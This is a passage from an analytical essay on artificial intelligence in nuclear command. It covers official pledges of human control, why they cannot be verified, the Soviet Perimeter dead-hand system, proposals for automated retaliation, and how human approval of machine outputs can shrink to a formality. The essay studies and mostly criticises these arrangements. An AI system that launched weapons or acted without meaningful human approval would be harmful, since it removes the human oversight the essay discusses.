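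An authoritarian leader who fears sharing power might even prefer a machine, because it has no ambitions of its own. If North Korea's ruler authorises a general to launch after his death, the general gains power now, and perhaps a reason to want the ruler dead. Singer himself observes that Chinese leaders want machines that follow orders from the top, and a system that carried out a dead leader's instructions could appeal to them for the same reason.

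Leaders may still reject the idea because a machine could wrongly conclude that they were dead. American officials came to see even pre-delegation to humans as more dangerous than useful, but a government that felt more exposed to a surprise attack could judge the risk differently. Singer's argument is persuasive about a leader who is alive and reachable, but it doesn't settle what that leader might arrange in case they are killed or cut off.

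### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the official statements. Several were made for meetings under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers. The table lists the main commitments, with key wording in quotation marks.

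| Who and when | What the commitment covers |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022, joint paper for the NPT conference | Human control of and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
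| US Congress, Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | The use of AI should leave intact the rule that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use |
| India, February 2026, foreign secretary's speech in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| United States, May 2026, report for the NPT conference | A human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use |
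| Russia, report for the 2026 NPT conference (unofficial machine translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI. China's government wrote in a November 2025 white paper that human beings must bear the "ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons must remain under human control. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea.

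Russia's stated position has changed. In October 2025, Su and colleagues listed Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as nuclear-armed states that had expressed no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference affirms a decisive human role and strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. This is more a description of present practice than a promise about the future. A "decisive" human role also leaves room for machines in other roles, and the quoted passage doesn't mention AI.

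Russia also seems unlikely to accept more precise language soon. In its comments on the UN resolution, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint but opposed phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. Pakistan, by contrast, used the phrase "meaningful human control." In its statement, Pakistan supports a principle and urges others to endorse it, but doesn't describe its own practice. Pakistan has also endorsed the document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the broad wording of the American, British and French paper.

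### "Informing and executing" or only "the decision to use"

The differences in wording matter because a nuclear decision depends on many earlier steps. Suppose the South's warning software reports forty incoming missiles and ranks three possible responses. The president has six minutes left and picks the top one. A person has made the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is all that the Biden–Xi wording clearly requires. The 2022 wording would also require human control over the warning and the ranking, since both informed the decision, and over the steps after the order, when crews authenticate it and launch the missiles.

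The broader wording is still vague, because governments have not said which actions are "critical". NORAD's Pathfinder software, for example, helps inform the president. The United States could say it keeps the pledge because officers check the picture Pathfinder produces. A critic could reply that officers cannot realistically check the software's work within minutes.

Congress's wording in Section 1638 is narrower. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decisions and assumes the president has made one. Singer generously reads the section as calling for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. He also writes that Biden and Xi agreed never to give AI the authority to initiate a launch, but their statement is less specific. A leader who switched on a dead-hand system could claim to have kept human control over the decision by setting its conditions in advance. The 2022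 wording makes that claim harder to defend because it also requires people to take part in executing the decision.

The American wording has also shifted slightly. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 drops "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". The new text could be read as stricter, because it has no exceptions and no longer applies only to critical actions, or as looser, because a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

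"Human control" has no agreed meaning. Su and colleagues note that one country may take it to mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. For a nuclear launch, the difference would be enormous. A system that launched unless an officer cancelled within two minutes would have a human on the loop, and a government could say it was under human control. Governments also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, while the American term also covers functions such as planning and situational awareness.

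### Why nobody can verify the promises

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count the missiles inside if a treaty lets them in, though New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired early in 2026. Neither method would reveal whether a person or a program had approved a launch order. Saltini and Pan (2024) conclude in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify the pledges, and that rules about something as intangible as AI would be exceedingly hard to check.

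An inspector would first need access to the software that warns a country of attack and carries its launch orders. This software is among a government's most closely guarded secrets, because a rival who understood it might learn how to disable it. Even a government willing to show its code could replace it as soon as the inspector left. The inspector also could not learn from the code how people used it, and an officer who weighs each warning carefully might leave the same records as one who accepts whatever the screen shows.

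The pledges may still be useful, because officials can cite them against a colleague who proposes more automation and governments can use them as a common starting point for talks. But they do little to reassure a government that already distrusts its rival. If Singer is right that leaders would never have considered handing over the decision, the two countries also gave up nothing by making the Biden–Xi statement, so it reveals little about how they will use AI at the earlier steps.

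### Proposals to make the promises operational

Saltini and Pan want governments to set a limit on the probability of an accidental launch instead of relying on the presence of a person. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where American regulators once prescribed particular safety features for reactors. By 1986 the regulators had also set a numerical goal that the chance of a large release of radioactive material be less than one in a million for each year a reactor operates. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

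Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts from a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the South's warning software reports a non-existent attack once every ten years. The backup system misses the error once in 100 times. When it does, the officers on duty also miss it once in 100 times, and the president then orders a launch once in 100 times. The yearly risk is

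0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million, right at the proposed limit. Now suppose that the officers have come to trust the software and miss half of the errors that reach them. The risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 200,000, although the same number of people are still in the loop.

The example also shows how fragile such estimates are. Each probability must account for the failures before it. If the backup system uses the same corrupted data as the warning software, it may miss the error nearly every time. Human responses are also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe presidents facing false alarms thousands of times, the way reactor engineers can test pumps and valves. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organizational failures are hard to measure, and that governments might find the exercise infeasible or might find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable.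 They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

A numerical limit wouldn't solve the problem of verification, since each government would have to make its own estimates from secret data. Saltini and Pan's standard also departs from the view that nuclear decisions belong to people by right, because under it a person's involvement matters only as far as it reduces the danger. Someone who cares about accountability would object to a machine deciding on nuclear war even if it stayed well within the limit.

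A government can also examine its own systems without waiting for its rivals. In a fail-safe review, independent experts periodically check whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for reviews that cover AI. She warns that older reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review of nuclear command alone might also miss the AI entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and other work outside the launch system.

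Reviewers might, for example, trace a single false report through the South's headquarters to see who would notice it and how soon. The government could fix any problems they found without showing its rivals anything, but the review would do little to reassure the North unless the South shared some of the results.

Su and colleagues propose a more diplomatic approach, in which nuclear-armed states would identify the AI features they find destabilizing and decide which nuclear functions need human oversight. The states would then support these rules with safety standards and reliability tests. Su and colleagues recommend starting with modest goals that governments could reach soon.

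Other proposals aim to give people more time. Nobel laureates and other experts who met at the Vatican in July 2026 called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). No one could enforce such a treaty without first defining "reckless". Their *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) also urges governments to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. Singer would rather regulate hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and can leave leaders only minutes to respond. Inspectors could at least count the missiles, and a president with twenty minutes could more easily question a machine's report than one with five.

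### What the United States and China have discussed

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing with one another how to put human control into practice. When Xi visited the White House in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, which American officials call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". There is no public indication so far that the dialogue has covered AI in nuclear command.

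The governments' accounts of the September meeting give only the general principle. The Chinese account affirms that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American one mentions an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. The plans include no means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), which compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Such measures can reduce secrecy and misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds.

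US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims in more detail in November. He expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover nuclear weapons as well as other strategic decisions that most of the earlier pledges leave out, such as whether to bomb an enemy's ports. But a human who is "involved" may have much less power than one in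 control, and Bessent didn't explain what makes an operation major.

The understanding also rests almost entirely on his account. No written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the next day but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

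Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AI is not among the points listed in Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). The United States and China were discussing AI separately.

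The planned US-China incident channel might connect the two subjects. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, notes in the same article that the governments would first have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. To set that threshold for nuclear command, each government would have to decide which failures it was willing to admit to a rival.

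## The view that two cases justify delegation: no time to decide, and no one left to decide

Some strategists accept that a president should ordinarily decide on nuclear war but think a government may let a machine order retaliation in two cases: when a leader has no time to decide, and when no leader is left to decide. Few people defend both exceptions. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, argue mainly from the lack of time. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, the best-known dead-hand system, in case an attack wiped out the leadership.

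### The argument in steps

The case for both exceptions runs as follows:

1. Strategic decisions usually improve with deliberation, because leaders can check a report, question their advisers and wait for more evidence.
2. A machine's advantages are speed and the ability to survive an attack that kills the leadership. It is no better placed than a president to judge whether the island is worth a nuclear war.
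3. A government that delegates while its leader is alive and has time therefore loses deliberation and gains nothing it needs.
4. If no leader can decide in time, or none can decide at all, there is no deliberation to lose.
5. A government should therefore delegate strategic decisions in those two cases and no others.

These steps don't give the conclusion enough support. Doing nothing has to be worse than letting the machine act, and whether it is depends on how much warning a state gets and whether its forces can survive an attack. The machine has to recognize the two cases reliably. There must also be no other person who could take over, but when a president dies, there are usually still successors, generals and launch crews.

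Retaliation would also do little for the South's people once the North had destroyed their capital. It is useful mainly if the North expects it and therefore doesn't attack.

### Acting on a warning and acting on an attack

Suppose the South's satellites show forty incoming missiles while guards are rushing the president to a bunker, and nobody has managed to explain the options. If a machine launches the South's missiles before the forty arrive, that is launch on warning without the president. If the warning is false, the South will have started a nuclear war.

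Suppose instead that two nuclear warheads have exploded over the South's capital. The president and the general staff are dead or cut off, and missile crews in the hills have intact missiles but no orders. A machine that launches now is responding to an attack that has already happened. Nuclear explosions are harder to fake or misread than a radar track, because they shake the ground, raise the air pressure and leave radiation. But the machine could still mistake an accidental explosion of one of the South's own warheads for an attack, or a damaged cable for the loss of the leadership.

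Delay does much less harm after decapitation. A president who hesitates over a warning may lose the country's silo missiles within minutes, but a submarine that has survived the attack will probably still be able to fire an hour later. The South therefore needs a system that survives, and speed matters little. Its engineers could make the system slow and hard to trigger.

One attack can create both problems. A missile fired from close by might give the president six minutes of warning and then destroy the capital.

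### How Perimeter worked

Thompson (2009) gives the most detailed popular account of Perimeter in the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. He interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, at length.

Thompson describes Perimeter as semi-dormant until a high official switched it on during a crisis. It then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether its communication links to the military leadership still worked.

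If the line to the General Staff was dead, the system treated the leadership as lost. According to Thompson, it then transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command. Field (2019) writes in *Strangelove redux* that three officers staffed that bunker.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, describes how command rockets would transmit the officers' launch order. After takeoff, the rockets would broadcast the order and the authorization codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. The signal could launch missiles in their silos without any action by the crews at the regimental command posts. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too.

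The chapter also sets out when a command centre could order retaliation without the leader. The equipment had to confirm that it had lost contact with the supreme commander, and sensors had to record nuclear explosions on national territory. The supreme commander also had to have authorized such a strike in advance, probably early in the conflict.

These rules resemble the pre-delegation that Eisenhower approved, but an American commander with advance authority judged for himself whether he could reach the president. In the Soviet system, equipment checked whether the leadership was out of contact, and the officers then decided whether to fire.

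Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads." A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and nothing would happen. If it was true, retaliation would come even if the leader died.

If the people involved with Perimeter are right, a system built to act when the leadership is lost can relieve the pressure to launch on warning. A state that delegates for the case where no one is left to decide then has less need to delegate for the case where there is no time. These people had reason to describe Perimeter favorably, but their argument doesn't rest on their motives. It requires a leader who trusts the system and is willing to lose any missiles the first strike destroys.

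### What is disputed about Perimeter

Accounts differ on how much of the process was automatic. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack Proof Command Post* (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would launch Russia's missiles automatically after a nuclear attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system in the early 1980s but instead gave the decision to a small group of duty officers deep underground.

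The chapter in Podvig's book gives Perimeter the smallest role, describing it as a reserve communication channel whose rockets people launch from a command centre under the regular procedure for retaliation. Under an earlier plan, once someone had switched the system on, the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The Soviet authorities rejected this plan, apparently because they feared the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

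These accounts are partly compatible. Officers in a bunker could receive the authority to launch, as Thompson describes, and then use the rockets to transmit the launch order. But the evidence for all of the accounts is thin. According to the notes to the Podvig chapter, there is almost no public information about the Russian command system, and Yarynich's writings are among the few sources. Thompson also relied on Yarynich, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

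Perimeter's present condition is even less certain. In 2009 Thompson described it as still in place but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, General Karakayev, told a newspaper that it existed and was still on combat duty. Sources also differ on the system's age. The Russian defence ministry's website dates it to 1986, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), but an introduction to a radio interview with Thompson on KPBS (2009) gives 1984.

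Ryabikhin also repeats an unconfirmed claim that the system's central component is based on artificial intelligence. He says its characteristics and capabilities are unknown, so the claim deserves little weight.

### What Perimeter is a precedent for

If most accounts are right, Soviet leaders left the launch decision to people when they built Perimeter. Equipment determined when authority should pass to other people, and a radio signal replaced the launch crews. Soviet leaders also considered automatic launch and rejected it. On that record, Perimeter is at least as much evidence against automatic launch as for it.

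The officers in the bunker may have been a weak safeguard. Thompson imagines a soldier alone underground, trained to follow checklists, who sees every sign that the enemy has just destroyed his country. Thompson asks whether any officer would hold back in that position. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

That doubt separates Perimeter from an automatic launcher. An officer might hear a radio station still broadcasting from a city that was supposedly in ruins, and wait. A government that wants to guarantee retaliation might consider that hesitation a defect.

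The Soviet Union also used automatic signals to restrain its leaders. According to the Podvig chapter, the supreme commander could issue a launch order only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To launch a first strike, he and the minister of defence would have had to order the central command post to generate that signal by hand, so he couldn't start a nuclear war alone. Such automation is compatible with the view that people must decide, because it can block a launch but can't begin one.

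### Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new missiles, either very fast or hard to detect, could leave a president at most six minutes to decide. They consider several ways out and find fault with each:

- The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways. It would then have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded.
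- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values", though they don't rule it out.
- It could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they faced the same danger and agreed to arms control. This fails if even one rival refuses to take part.

They then propose an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They were tentative about it in 2019, writing that AI is "no panacea" and that whether the United States built such a system or chose another option was not their main concern.

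Five years later, their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, was more definite and described how the system would work. After an election, the new president would study a comprehensive set of possible first strikes with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which would have two modes.

Manual mode is a form of decision support. The software processes warning data faster than today's system and shows the president the option closest to his or her earlier choice, and the president decides. In automatic mode, the system detects the incoming weapons, finds the closest prepared response and authorizes it. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary, hoping to discourage an attack.

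Lowther and McGiffin also propose a safeguard against errors. Several algorithms of different designs would perform each task, and the system would pass a result on only if all of them agreed. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in.

Under the proposal, the president still deliberates, but months or years earlier and without an attack under way. That could be an improvement. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would face the decision without practice. But a president could rehearse without delegating the launch decision, and manual mode would preserve most of the benefit.

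They write that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. This is hard to accept for automatic mode, because the system would have to decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it most resembled. Suppose the South's president has prepared a strike on Northern missile bases in case the North attacks missile bases, and a strike on Northern cities in case it attacks cities. Thirty missiles then appear to be heading for a naval base inside a large Southern port, a case the president has never considered. The software has to class this as one kind of attack or the other, and millions of lives in the North depend on which it picks.

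The safeguard requires a person to step in when the algorithms disagree, but automatic mode is for situations in which people have no time. Anyone who could settle the disagreement in time could probably have approved the launch too. If nobody can settle it, the system fails to respond to the kind of confusing attack its designers want it for.

The name "dead hand" is also misleading for Lowther and McGiffin's American system, which, as Field observes, wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. Perimeter looked for evidence that an attack had happened and that the leadership was out of contact, whereas the American system could launch on a warning while the president was alive and reachable.

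### The main replies

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served as a senior Pentagon official, told Field in 2019 that a state with a secure second strike can tolerate less warning because it can always retaliate. Field notes Lowther and McGiffin's reply that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. But their automatic mode wouldn't prevent that either, because launching early can't stop warheads already in flight. It can save American missiles and perhaps destroy some that the enemy has held back.

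O'Brien (2019) gives the fullest reply in *Whither Skynet?*. He thinks Lowther and McGiffin exaggerate how much the new Russian weapons change, and he doubts that an automated system could cope with the information it would receive in a crisis. They had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien answers that Go players can see every stone, even if their opponent's intentions are hidden. He expects that an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war, then attack the sensors and communication lines once fighting began.

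The designers must therefore decide what the system does when it loses several sensors. If it stops and waits, an enemy can disable it by attacking the sensors. If it keeps operating, it might launch because of a fault or a limited conventional attack, and O'Brien asks why it would then do any better than the people it replaces.

O'Brien does see a use for AI in intelligence analysis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, first at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. O'Brien thinks software that linked such reports quickly would be invaluable, provided that people made the decisions.

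He also suggests cheaper ways to keep someone in command. The United States could add mobile command posts, restore mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft, or send its submarines to sea with letters of last resort, as Britain does. These measures deal well with the loss of the leadership but do less to protect missiles in silos, which an attacker could still destroy while the president was in the air. The case for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal therefore depends heavily on how much the United States needs those missiles to survive an attack.

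Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without looking at the forces it would help to control. A state that gave up the forces most exposed to a first strike would no longer have to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous.

Lin also writes that there has been no serious proposal to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode looks like a counterexample. Lin may regard the choices a president makes in advance as the real decision, or he may not consider the proposal serious. But automatic mode does delegate the launch, because the system would launch without further approval from the president.

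### Which states would want automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) extends his earlier reply to states in general. Automation can give a nuclear force speed and endurance, but it may be less reliable. A state that is confident of its second strike gains little from the extra speed and has good reason to avoid the risk, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack has more to gain. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

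Horowitz adds that autocrats may be more tempted too, because they often distrust their own soldiers. An algorithm could reduce the number of people who might disobey a launch order. He presents all of this as a hypothesis, since there is very little evidence yet about how armed forces will use newer AI in nuclear systems.

Perimeter fits the hypothesis only if second-strike confidence means confidence that command will survive as well as weapons. The Soviet Union had a huge arsenal, including submarines, but it could less easily count on someone with authority surviving to give the order.

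In the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials apply similar reasoning to Russia and the United States. Chris McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms, says Russia is the only country with an automated decision system. He argues that the Russians built it because "they don't trust their people to use the weapon" and because their armed forces are less professional. An automated system might be preferable for Russia if an attack killed its leadership.

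In his view, the United States has no such need. American crews train extensively to follow a launch order, and the government has prepared many backups in case an attack kills the president. Removing people would therefore add substantial risk for very little benefit.

McGuire's explanation does not show why Soviet leaders, if they distrusted their officers, left the launch to officers in a bunker. The reason may be that they needed to trust far fewer people. A few chosen officers could send the signal, and silo missiles would then launch without the regimental crews. Distrust of soldiers therefore explains automating the relay of orders better than it explains automating the decision to launch.

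Like Singer, Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on the US National Security Council, objects to automation because he sees using nuclear weapons as a political decision. He says that if cold analysis were enough, the United States could have fed its war plan to a computer long ago, without modern AI.

Neither McGuire nor Vaddi insists that a person approve every step after the first decision. McGuire wants a person to make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that once a nuclear war has begun, leaders will delegate other decisions, many of them perhaps to AI. Vaddi imagines a president, perhaps thirty years from now, approving one overall plan and leaving autonomous weapons to find its targets.

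This would allow a machine to act in a case that the two exceptions leave out, since the president might be alive and have time to think. It is also unclear how the rule applies to retaliation. If the North has destroyed the South's capital, nuclear war has already begun, but the South has not yet made its own initial decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire doesn't say whether his rule refers to the start of the war or to the South's decision.

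### Automatic launch, transfer and relay

"Automated retaliation" covers three arrangements that leave very different decisions to the machine. Suppose again that nuclear explosions have destroyed the South's capital.

With automatic launch, the system concludes that the North has attacked and that the leadership is gone, then fires the missiles. With automatic transfer, it reaches the same conclusions but gives launch authority to officers in a bunker, who may refuse to use it. With automatic relay, the president gave the order before dying, and the system only transmits it to the forces.

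| Arrangement | What the machine decides | Who proposed, built or described it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Whether the conditions for retaliation exist, and therefore whether to launch | Soviet planners, who later rejected it; Lowther and McGiffin, who would also launch on warning |
| Automatic transfer | When authority passes to other people | The Soviet Union, in the accounts of Thompson and Hoffman |
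| Automatic relay | Nothing about whether to launch | The Soviet Union, in the Podvig chapter; the United States, whose launch message system Horowitz describes |

Yarynich spoke warmly of Perimeter, so he can be counted as a defender of automatic transfer. McGuire thinks an automated chain of command might suit Russia after a decapitation strike, but he doesn't specify which arrangement he means. Horowitz explains why insecure states might want automatic launch but doesn't recommend it, and he suggests that governments agree to keep people in control of launch decisions. O'Brien wants people to decide, with letters of last resort as one fallback. Lin also puts people at the centre of nuclear command, and he doubts that a person who only receives a machine's recommendation has much control.

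Shanahan is stricter, saying that human judgement must govern both the authorization and the execution of a launch. Sending an order by radio would meet that requirement, but Perimeter's command rockets might not, because they could launch silo missiles without the crews who would otherwise have carried out the order.

Automatic relay is the easiest of the three to defend, since a person has already decided. But the order may be out of date when it arrives. The North might have offered a ceasefire in the meantime, and nobody would be left to withdraw the order. A relay can also become a system that launches by default. If the president's order is "launch at noon unless I cancel", the president's death or a broken link is enough to cause a launch. This is close to the plan the Soviet authorities rejected.

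Automatic transfer suits the case of a missing leadership well. After decapitation, a country usually still has people who could decide, but they lack the authority or the codes. A transfer gives them both and keeps human judgement. It still depends on equipment to detect that the leadership is gone, and a false detection would put a nuclear arsenal in the hands of a few junior officers while the president was still alive.

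Automatic launch requires the stronger assumption that nobody fit to decide has survived anywhere, or that the government doesn't trust the survivors. A few officers in a protected bunker could use the command rockets to launch the silo missiles even if the personnel at the missile units were dead, a case Ryabikhin describes Perimeter as covering. Automatic launch adds the certainty that no surviving officer will refuse.

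## The view that delegation will spread further as AI improves

Perimeter and the American "dead hand" proposed by Lowther and McGiffin both involve deliberate delegation under written conditions. Other writers expect machines to take over more military decisions gradually, as AI improves. Some predict that delegation will spread whatever the official rule says, because armed forces will rely on machine advice until human approval means little. Others argue that delegation should spread once machines judge better than people. Someone may accept the prediction and still dread the outcome. It is also possible to think a machine would decide more wisely than a president but doubt that any president will allow it.

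### AI in American nuclear command

Singer may well be right that no leader would knowingly give a machine the decision to launch. Delegation could still spread through decision support, which the official pledges permit, if the software takes over more of the human decision-maker's work each year.

American early warning already relies on software such as NORAD's Pathfinder to merge sensor data, and Congress has encouraged further uses of AI. In Section 1638, Congress asks that AI leave human action in the launch process intact, but also describes AI as an opportunity to make early-warning and communication networks more secure and planning more efficient.

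General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in November 2024 that he wanted AI to speed up planning, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). If a president asked how to carry out an idea, he wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also hoped AI would speed up intelligence work and reports on the state of his forces. He said STRATCOM would never have anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which comes close to starting a nuclear war.

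Air Force and Space Force officers described other uses at a symposium in 2025. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner for the command that runs American bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity. Another general on the panel, Andrew Gebara, said the president would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

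In these statements, officers mostly described what they hoped for, so the statements don't establish what has entered service. In March 2026, the STRATCOM commander said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, which suggests that at least some of what officers hoped for has entered service.

The uses also differ in how much they could affect a president's choice. Maintenance software has almost no effect. Message-routing software affects whether an order arrives, but not whether the president gives one. Warning and planning software have far more influence because they shape what the president believes and which options he or she sees. Suppose the South's president asks for a response that would stop the Northern landing without hitting any city. The software generates 400 plans in two minutes and presents the three it ranks highest. The president chooses freely among those three,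 but the plan most likely to end the war may be one of the 397 that nobody in the room has seen.

TWZ's report of Neuman's remarks makes it fairly clear how hard it could be for a person to check the AI. He wanted a person in the loop because corrupted data could produce a wrong output. But he wanted AI to choose the message routes because a human operator wouldn't be able to tell which of a hundred signals an enemy had compromised. The same operator couldn't do much to check the software's choice of route.

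### How a person's approval becomes a formality

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think human approval will break down in a fast war. They compare the officers giving that approval to two characters in the sitcom *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt moves too fast for them, the women hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees that none got past unwrapped and orders the belt to go faster.

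In their account, sensors and drones first produce more decisions than people can handle, and each delay makes the next decision more out of date. A queue forms. The officers can't slow the war down, so they look for ways to clear it:

- They can bundle decisions. The Southern general's staff might approve forty pairings of drones and targets as one package, without looking at each.
- They can defer to the software, accepting its list after a glance.
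- They can change its settings without permission, for example so that it handles "routine" targets alone.

The records would still show a person in the loop in the first two cases, and perhaps in the third.

Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli user of Lavender, a system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza as targets. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders had decided how much checking was enough, and operators were not simply giving way under pressure.

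Hill and Gerras write about targeting in conventional war. Only the editor's introduction to their article raises nuclear weapons, and the argument needs some changes to fit them. A president faces one launch decision rather than a queue of thousands, but that decision combines several judgments. To approve a strike, the president must accept within a few minutes that the warning is real, that the software has identified the right attacker and that the targets suit the purpose. The officers who check sensor alerts every day face something closer to a queue, and the president depends on them.

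Instructions can also leave a person no room for judgement. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) imagines two versions of a "Flash War" between countries that threaten each other with annihilation and use AI to watch for attacks. In one version, each country's system retaliates automatically. In the other, people watch the system's output, under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both versions, one system malfunctions and everyone dies. Critch argues that the mutual threats help to cause the war, whether people or AI systems carry out each step. American practice leaves more room for judgement than these orders do, since nothing obliges a president to launch.

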